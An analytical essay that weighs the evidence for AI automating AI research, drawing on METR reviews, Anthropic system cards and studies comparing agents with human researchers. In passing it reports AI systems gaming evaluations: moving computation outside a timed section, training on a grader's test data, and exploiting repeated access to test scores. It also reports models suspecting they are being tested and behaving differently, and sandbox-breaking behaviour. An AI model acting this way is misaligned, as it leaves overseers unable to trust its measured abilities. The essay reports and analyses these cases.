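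Anthropic's April statement may no longer hold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said in a public document in August that the speed-up from AI was not yet twofold. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher.

Even a direct measure of progress can be disputed. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle this and have to take METR's judgement on trust, because Anthropic removed most of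 the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence.

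METR's finding is about acceleration and doesn't show how much the work still depends on the researchers. Staff told METR that AI advances research at Anthropic mainly by assisting researchers rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

### What records show that tests cannot

Defenders of this evidence can reply that it comes from real research, on a scale that no laboratory test can match. A test designer has to choose tasks with clear answers, while real work is full of vague instructions and broken tools. Staff also have little reason to keep using a tool that wastes their time. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own agents, but it could have used the chips that ran them for something else.

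The records include a small case of AI replacing people, in helping researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for this. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead.

Records can also correct an exaggerated view of AI. Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks were more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap arises because a benchmark may time a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times as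 fast. The rest suggests that success on tidy tasks is a poor guide to success on untidy ones. These short estimates do not support the task claim, which is about whether AI can ever complete a task of several hours, not whether it does so 80% of the time.

But a large number of tasks does not correct for bias in how they were selected. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem with self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving. A company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer disengagements than one that tested a better car in heavy traffic, and driving more miles on quiet roads would not make the comparison fairer. Researchers likewise choose which tasks to give their agents. The success rate will overstate how well AI does research in general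 if they keep back tasks they expect it to fail, and understate it if they do easy tasks themselves because explaining them would take longer. Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% also do not show that Claude is the better researcher, because the companies used different tasks and different rules for success.

### Records that would say more about replacement

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and several would be better evidence than lines of code. They think companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they have, how they allocate computing power, and capital's share of research spending. If AI were replacing people, spending should shift from salaries to chips, and teams should get more done without growing. None of these metrics is conclusive alone. A company that is expanding quickly may hire more researchers even while AI takes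 over much of the old work, and capital's share may rise only because the company is training larger models.

Recording how researchers spend their time would take more effort but reveal more. If they shifted from writing code to choosing experiments, that would suggest that AI had taken over a task. If they also spent less time choosing experiments and checking results, and the results stayed as good, that would be evidence against the project claim. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what it is allowed to do without permission, and how many of its errors human reviewers miss. The missed errors matter because a company could also reduce supervision time by checking the AI's work less carefully.

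Companies could also search their existing logs for periods when researchers were on holiday, ill or working on another team while their agents kept running. If projects did as well in the weeks when nobody directed them, that would be better evidence of replacement than any figure for the share of code that AI writes. The comparison would have to account for researchers taking holidays when a project is quiet and leaving plans behind. A two-week absence would also show little about who chooses next year's research. But the logs would record what the AI did without the person, which none of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published so far show.

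## What system cards say and how far to trust them

A system card contains records, tests, and a verdict on whether a model has reached a threshold in the company's safety rules. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, is a good example because the company gave its reasons and admitted where they were weak. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but with "less confidence than for any prior model".

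### Tests that count only when a model fails

Anthropic used to rely on rule-out tests. These are tasks that a system would very probably manage if it could greatly speed up AI research, so failing them is strong evidence that it can't. Passing them shows much less, because a system may meet these basic requirements and still lack other things that research needs. For each task, Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would take to reach a given score:

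| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (standard scaffold) | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, so lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | under 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× | over 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
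| Writing a compiler for a new language | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview cleared all the four-hour and eight-hour thresholds and two of the three 40-hour thresholds. Anthropic did not use these results in its decision because the tests were saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The compiler task still left some room for improvement, so Anthropic's figures don't fully support its remark that the model exceeds top human thresholds on all the tasks. But a shortfall on one programming task could not support a conclusion about research.

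Saturation removed a reason to think the model was safely below the threshold, but it was not evidence that the model had crossed it.

The scores would have been unreliable without checks on how Mythos Preview got them. In the language-model task, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded runs with such faults, and people reviewed every run that produced a top score.

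Outside testing by METR has the same limit. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. According to The Decoder, it gives no precise estimates above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long, and Mythos Preview was the first model to score in that range.

### What 18 members of staff thought

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of being able to after three more months of work on its scaffold. The weaknesses respondents reported included managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its own work, and research judgement (choosing problems and experiments, and deciding which results to trust).

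One person in 18 is about 6%. If the 18 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who agreed would reach about 27%. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still collect opinions about a matter of fact. If the one person who said yes had given the model an entry-level researcher's whole job for a month, that answer would be stronger evidence than 17 guesses. Anthropic does not report what any of the 18 had tried.

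The survey question also covered only the most junior researchers, while the threshold concerns the company's entire research staff. Even 18 answers of "yes" would therefore not have shown that the model could replace senior scientists. Well-founded answers of "no" from all 18 people would have shown that it could not replace the entire staff, because that includes the junior researchers. The answers were much closer to a unanimous "no", but five of the 18 people had doubts.

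### A trend that steepened

The threshold can also be met if AI doubles the pace of progress. To measure that pace, Anthropic adapted an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, developed by the research group Epoch AI. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers on a single scale, even when nobody has taken every test. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

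Anthropic then plotted its best models' scores over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divided the second slope by the first. If scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 25, for example, the ratio would be 2.5. Anthropic tried three dates for the break between the lines and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide because each line is based on only a handful of models and few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, but most of the range is above two. Anthropic also uses the overall pace as a way to rule out a doubling caused by AI, since AI can hardly have doubled the pace if the pace has not risen. This measure also failed to rule anything out, and the verdict depended on what had caused the acceleration.

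Anthropic gave four reasons for not crediting AI with the gains. The most direct was that it had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that the models of the time had given no significant help. Anthropic calls this the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the advances are secret, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. The people interviewed may claim too much of the credit, but the models they had were weaker than Mythos Preview, and an outsider with access could check their account against their records.

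The second reason was that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the trend cannot show what Mythos Preview itself will do. That is a fair point about Mythos Preview, but it does not show that earlier models had no part in the acceleration. If those models had caused it, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold without noticing.

The other two reasons, already mentioned, are that a fourfold gain in staff output need not double progress, and that early claims of AI breakthroughs turned out to be smaller when Anthropic investigated them. Both concern Mythos Preview's own effect, which the second reason does not address, but they depend on staff estimates and internal reviews that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat.

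### The judgement that decided the matter

The verdict was based mainly on Anthropic's experience of using the model in its daily work. The model did "not seem close" to being able to substitute for the company's researchers, especially senior ones. This was the view of one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked with employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic considers the decision informed but says it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

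When a model passes every well-defined test, any weakness it still has must be hard to test. But anyone could make that argument about any model indefinitely, so a claim that the model still falls short needs observable evidence. Anthropic provided a little, in its staff's list of weaknesses and three examples of failures. It could have gone further by giving the model twenty vague, week-long assignments, giving junior staff similar ones, and asking managers to judge the results without knowing who did the work.

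The judgement also rested on a short trial. Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February and published the card six weeks later, so nobody had watched it work through a long project.

Anthropic inferred "cannot double our progress" from "cannot replace our researchers". It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that only a system able to replace many senior staff, or one with extreme and obvious specialised skills, could speed up progress that much. Without this inference, the officer's impression would have addressed only whether the model could replace researchers.

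### What METR made of the previous decision

METR examined similar reasoning about the previous model in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of its tests had saturated. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, some results from its monitoring for acceleration, and an internal review of the report. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

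METR had several complaints about the survey, including its coarse answer options. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If Anthropic used the same options for Mythos Preview, the average estimate of those 18 people could have been anywhere from 17% to 53%.

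The survey's opening line described it to staff as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards low answers. Based on its own experiments, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer higher than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but following up only with those five could only lower the number of high answers. If one person in five had misread the question, that would be one of the five with high answers and about two of the eleven with low ones. Checking only the high answers would reduce the number of high answers from five to four, while checking everyone would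 raise it to six.

One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no". METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the original version of its review, then removed the complaint from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. An error of one in 16 does not change the conclusion, but readers of the public report could not have found the error.

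METR also objected to inferring low risk from the lack of full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction. The same objection applies to the Mythos Preview card's argument that a model unable to replace many senior researchers is unlikely to double progress.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

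Both kinds of supporting evidence were weaker for Mythos Preview. METR's tests could no longer measure the model precisely, and Anthropic had restricted access to partners working on cybersecurity, so silence from the public was evidence of almost nothing. Readers therefore had to rely more on Anthropic's own judgement, which outsiders were less able to check.

### Later verdicts

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic also called its verdict on novel chemical and biological weapons much less clear than for earlier models.

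Anthropic developed a test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic keeps Model 2, the highest scorer, for internal use. A system card for a released model can therefore be accurate and still understate what the company's best models can do.

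Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "well below" the company's human researchers and that the model's effect on internal progress was in line with current trends. METR's tests were consistent with that. But matching the trend is reassuring only if the trend is slow, and by the autumn it was not. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

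In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic judged in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The next day Anthropic told investors something that sounds like the opposite. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". (A bot is the article's co-author, but the article links to the filing, so readers can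 check the quotation.)

A week later OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for self-improvement. The latest verdicts from the three companies are these:

| Company | What the verdict covers | Verdict | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 | Not met | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling progress |
| Anthropic | Expected models and overall pace | Met | Doubling progress |
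| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Met | As useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Not reached | Abilities that could weaken society's control of AI risks |

### How far the thresholds explain the verdicts

Anthropic and OpenAI could have given opposite verdicts on the same model. OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Suppose that would double their output. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. Even if the true gain was half that, the model would have been at or near OpenAI's High level in April, seven months before OpenAI announced that one of its own models had reached it. This comparison ignores the help that AI already gave in 2024, which is part of OpenAI's baseline. So GPT-6.2 Astra's "met" and Mythos 5.2's "not met" are no evidence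 that OpenAI's model is the better researcher. Google's "not reached" can't be compared with either verdict, because Google defines its levels by possible harm to society.

Anthropic reached both verdicts under one policy, which requires only a forecast of a doubling. Zinner defends this because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

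The filing also weakens a premise of the April decision, which was that AI was unlikely to double Anthropic's progress without being able to replace many senior researchers. By November, Anthropic expected the doubling but said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its staff.

Some disagreement remains even when people use the same threshold and much of the same data. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. That figure covers all of the acceleration, whatever share of it came from AI. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's findings as showing that it "has already been crossed". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz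 (2026) accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers on the subject. The estimate is so uncertain and so close to the threshold that "met" and "not met" describe nearly the same situation.

Thresholds also change. Mowshowitz expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless technically crosses it, and to take precautions if a model that seems dangerous technically does not. The first prediction has some support. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" many models already crossed its threshold for novel weapons, and said it would probably revise the policy to match its intentions. The August report lists new wording for that threshold and for the one on AI research. Anthropic announced these changes, but a series of "not crossed" verdicts is weaker evidence when the wording changes between them.

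### Which way a statement cuts

A company that sells AI gains when its models seem capable, but also when they stay below a threshold that brings duties. At its research threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and do more ambitious security research. These duties are a burden but don't stop development, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid the threshold than if crossing it meant a pause.

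Likelihood ratios show how much such incentives matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would announce "not crossed" 95% of the time when its model had not crossed the threshold, and 50% of the time when it had. The announcement then favours "not crossed" by a ratio of only 1.9. If the same company announces that its model has crossed, the ratio in favour of crossing is 50 to 5, or 10. An admission against the company's interests therefore deserves much more weight than a denial that serves them.

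Most statements in a system card serve one of the company's interests and harm another. The fourfold gain in staff output advertises the product. The examples of failures make the product look worse, but they support a verdict that spares Anthropic some work, as does crediting people for the faster trend. Neither kind of statement goes purely against Anthropic's interests, so being embarrassing does not by itself make the reported failures especially trustworthy.

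Anthropic's statements about its own process are closer to real admissions, since it gains little by making them. In the Mythos Preview card, it reported finding oversights late in its evaluation that could have made it underestimate the model, and it warned that its judgements increasingly rest on subjective impressions. Its decision to withhold the model from general sale is also better evidence than its statements because it gave up revenue, although a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. But Anthropic made that decision because of cyberattacks, so it isn't evidence about the model's research ability.

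The prospectus is harder to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest share offering ever, and investors may like to hear that progress is doubling. But a company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which discourages it from making things up and encourages it to mention every possible risk. So Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold was not simply against its interest.

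In the filing, Anthropic warned on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. That admission makes every "not crossed" finding in its earlier system cards less trustworthy, because it shows that the company can miss an acceleration even when it is looking for one.

### What outside access adds

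When a system card states its methods, readers can check some of its claims without trusting the company. Outsiders can build a version of the capability index from public benchmarks, though not the version that includes Anthropic's internal tests. They can't repeat the interviews about what caused the faster trend, so for most readers those interviews are little better evidence than the company's word.

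Access for outsiders partly makes up for this, and the terms have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report and a later review of a different risk, but vetoed neither. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the later review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. For METR's November work, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

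Scripps News reports that METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. However, METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and later suggested that the company might have crossed its own threshold, which is evidence that this incentive doesn't decide its findings.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and adding more testers does not solve this problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside organisations tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Such suspicion makes a model's failure on a test meant to rule out an ability harder to interpret.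 It casts less doubt on a success, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one under a careful grader.

Professional audits may come next. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set. The companies will also choose their own auditors.

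An auditor could still catch things that readers can't, as METR did with the miscounted survey answer. It could check whether a company reported all its runs, who contributed to an advance, and whether a secret model outperforms the one in the card. But to replace an official's impression of a model with a measurement, the auditor would have to set its own research assignments and publish the results.

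### What a card can establish about the claims

The Mythos Preview card is strong evidence against the task claim, whatever the verdict on the threshold. The tasks were well specified, computers scored them, and people checked the best runs for cheating. Two results matched work that Anthropic estimates would take an expert 40 hours. Even if those estimates were four times too high, the work would still take an expert more than a working day. A company could invent such results, but it would risk exposure once outsiders tested the model.

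As of April 2026, the card moderately supports the project claim. Staff reported that the model had trouble with vague, week-long tasks and with verification, and outside testers independently saw it judge ideas poorly. Neither group reported giving the model a field and a budget and waiting for a paper. A card could refute the project claim if the company included the complete record of one such attempt, the number of attempts, and the reviewers' verdicts.

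A system card mostly reports what the company believes about the staff claim. That belief is some evidence, because Anthropic pays its researchers a great deal and would profit from noticing that it no longer needed them. But employees may be reluctant to declare themselves replaceable, and six weeks of using a model alongside them is a poor test of whether it could replace them. A "met" verdict would not refute the staff claim, because neither OpenAI's High level nor Anthropic's doubling of progress requires AI to replace the researchers.

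## Tests that compare AI with human researchers

Several research groups have given AI systems and people the same kind of problem and compared the results. These tests measure how well people do, which system cards mostly don't. One group found that an AI designed experiments more efficiently than experts did. Another gave AI agents two real research questions, and experts firmly rejected the papers they produced. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the groups tested different abilities.

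### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, people and AI work on the same task with the same time and tools. Testers can rarely match everything, because an AI works through the night, can run in many copies at once, and costs much less per hour. They have to decide whether to give both sides the same hours, chips or money, and this choice can determine who wins.

The comparison also needs a suitable human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task under stated conditions. Students are easier to beat than specialists, and the average specialist is easier to beat than the best of several. People who grade the work should not know whether a human or an AI produced it, because they may judge AI work more harshly or more leniently.

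A test can meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. It has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used the speed at which papers gather citations as a measure of research taste (also called research judgement). A model could do well on such a test by identifying fashionable topics, even if it could not identify which experiments are worth running.

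### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research judgement, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. It used eight new problems in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The person or model taking the test described each experiment in words. For every participant, a separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran the experiment on a single chip and reported the result. The agent was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing time, and a program scored the final result on hidden data.

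Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the baseline. This standard is demanding because, with three experts on a problem, an AI exactly as good as a typical one of them would beat the best of the three only a quarter of the time. But the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which many researchers at AI companies now do. A laboratory that wanted to replace its staff would need to compare AI with researchers who use it.

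The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

*compute multiplier* = *expert's computing time to reach a score* / *AI's computing time to reach the same score*

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123. For the price of one expert's attempt, a laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result.

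The figure of 2.3 is less precise than it looks, even apart from the wide interval. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.0 with the experts, then multiplied the two ratios. They also count the full 40 hours for whichever side ends with the lower score, even if it reached that score earlier, which exaggerates the other side's lead. Suppose an expert reaches their final score after 25 hours, while a model reaches the same score after 20 hours and goes on to do better. The multiplier would be 2, although the model was only 1.25 times as fast to that score.

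The pace of improvement also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models, which indicates whether AI makes scarce chips go further, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final score relative to the expert's indicates whether AI finds better solutions, regardless of computing time. It has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

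The experts still did some things better. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

The test gives no evidence that people are more inventive than AI, and it may not require invention. An AI classified 540 of the models' chosen submissions and found none with a major component that was missing from the published literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% changed a known method.

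### When people choose the problem and the score

Anthropic's best-known project of this kind concerned a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this, researchers let a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one, and look for ways to make the strong model better than its teacher. They measure success as the share of a gap that a method recovers:

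*share recovered* = (*trained model's score* − *weak model's score*) / (*strong model's score with correct labels* − *weak model's score*)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% but would score 80% with correct labels, the method has recovered half of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared what they learned.

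These two numbers don't show that the agents were four times as good as the researchers. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also build on the people's code, so Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* starts its graph of their progress from the human result. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see their score on the test data each time.

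The last of these advantages matters most, because it lets an agent improve its score without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak model's labels. On programming questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models' solutions were more often right. They also kept lucky random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. Wen and colleagues had expected some cheating, so they based the main result on a third dataset, of people's preferences between chatbot answers, because it was harder to exploit. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very tight.

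A method that really solved the problem should also work elsewhere. The agents' best method carried over to the mathematics and programming questions, but another method failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems. The result improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, so this is weak evidence that it can't work at that scale. But the 97% result, which some people cite as a research breakthrough, had not yet helped a real product.

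Chen, Wen and Kirchner corrected some of these faults in a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Opus 4.8 train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program checked their best methods on a benchmark they did not know about. The top method improved the model's behaviour on that benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains held on larger models. This is much better evidence that agents can find methods that work beyond the test they were trying to pass.

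Its human baseline is less convincing. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

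### Two papers that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research that has no numerical score. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the original findings were not public, the agent could not look them up.

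They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives data unlike what it can handle. Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for chips, and internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the project's collaborators, because 9 of 11 had expected, in a survey before the runs, that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and they also gave the agents an extra day and asked for clearer writing.

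The authors nevertheless gave the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and never started over. The agent working on tables abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that what it was looking for could not be found. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

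The authors knew that an AI had written the papers they graded, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, the agents also had their drafts reviewed by another AI that saw only the paper, and it made many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance. This only partly supports the authors' grades, because nobody showed that reviewer a good paper, which it might also have rejected.

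It is also unclear whether a person could have succeeded in six days, since the original researchers spent months on their papers and used far more computing time. However, the agents left money unspent, which weakens the case that limited resources caused their failure. A poor set-up may also explain the failure, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. It made many of the same mistakes, although unlike the earlier agents it ran out of money.

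Two failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, by the formula for runs without a success. That figure assumes the attempts were independent, but both used the same model and scaffold. The collaborators had given the agents a median 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". If that was right for each paper, two rejections would happen about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), so the count alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of the agents' ability.

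The reviews and logs are more informative than the count. A score of 1 is well short of success, and the agents failed in similar ways on different questions. But deciding why an agent failed takes judgement. Some of the lead researchers say they are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or merely got stuck on an early idea.

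### When AI papers pass review

Some papers produced by AI systems have done better in peer review. Kirgis and colleagues report that a system called AI Scientist-v2 had three papers in blind review at a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Workshops are smaller events with lower standards. But in the same year, a system called Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, with human help on the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

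Acceptance is a noisy measure, however. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted. Kirgis and colleagues chose their method partly to avoid these problems, but it left them with a tiny sample and reviewers who knew what they were reading.

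In all the comparisons with people described so far, somebody gave the AI its problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a project in which AI agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each paper twice. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse rated a paper clearly good enough in only 3 of its 10 reviews. For a main conference, Muse rated none good enough, and Gemini's verdicts were "borderline" or "no". Both rated the papers much higher for correctness than for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the paper's main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

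This suggests that the agents chose safe questions, but AI reviewers are a weak substitute for experts. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that a paper can read as sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described. The test also had no human baseline, and many questions that people choose have partly predictable answers too.

### Judging the next step and the next project

Researchers make many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using records of its own staff working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better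 than what the person had done. The suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

These figures do not show that the models have better judgement than the staff. An average chess player who is shown only positions in which a master blundered will often find a better move, but would still lose a game to the master. Anthropic makes the same point and uses the test only to compare models with each other. The rise from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence that the models have improved, though with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

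In a footnote, Anthropic reports that the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in a second set of 127 moments, at which the person had made a strong choice. If every decision were one of these two kinds, a model that won 64% of the time when people went wrong and 20% of the time when they chose well would win more than half of all decisions only if people went wrong more than about 68% of the time. How often they actually go wrong is unknown because Anthropic chose both sets deliberately. To compare models with people, Anthropic would need to pick moments at random and find a judge that does not share Claude's preferences. It would also have to try the models' suggestions, since hindsight shows only where the person's choice led.

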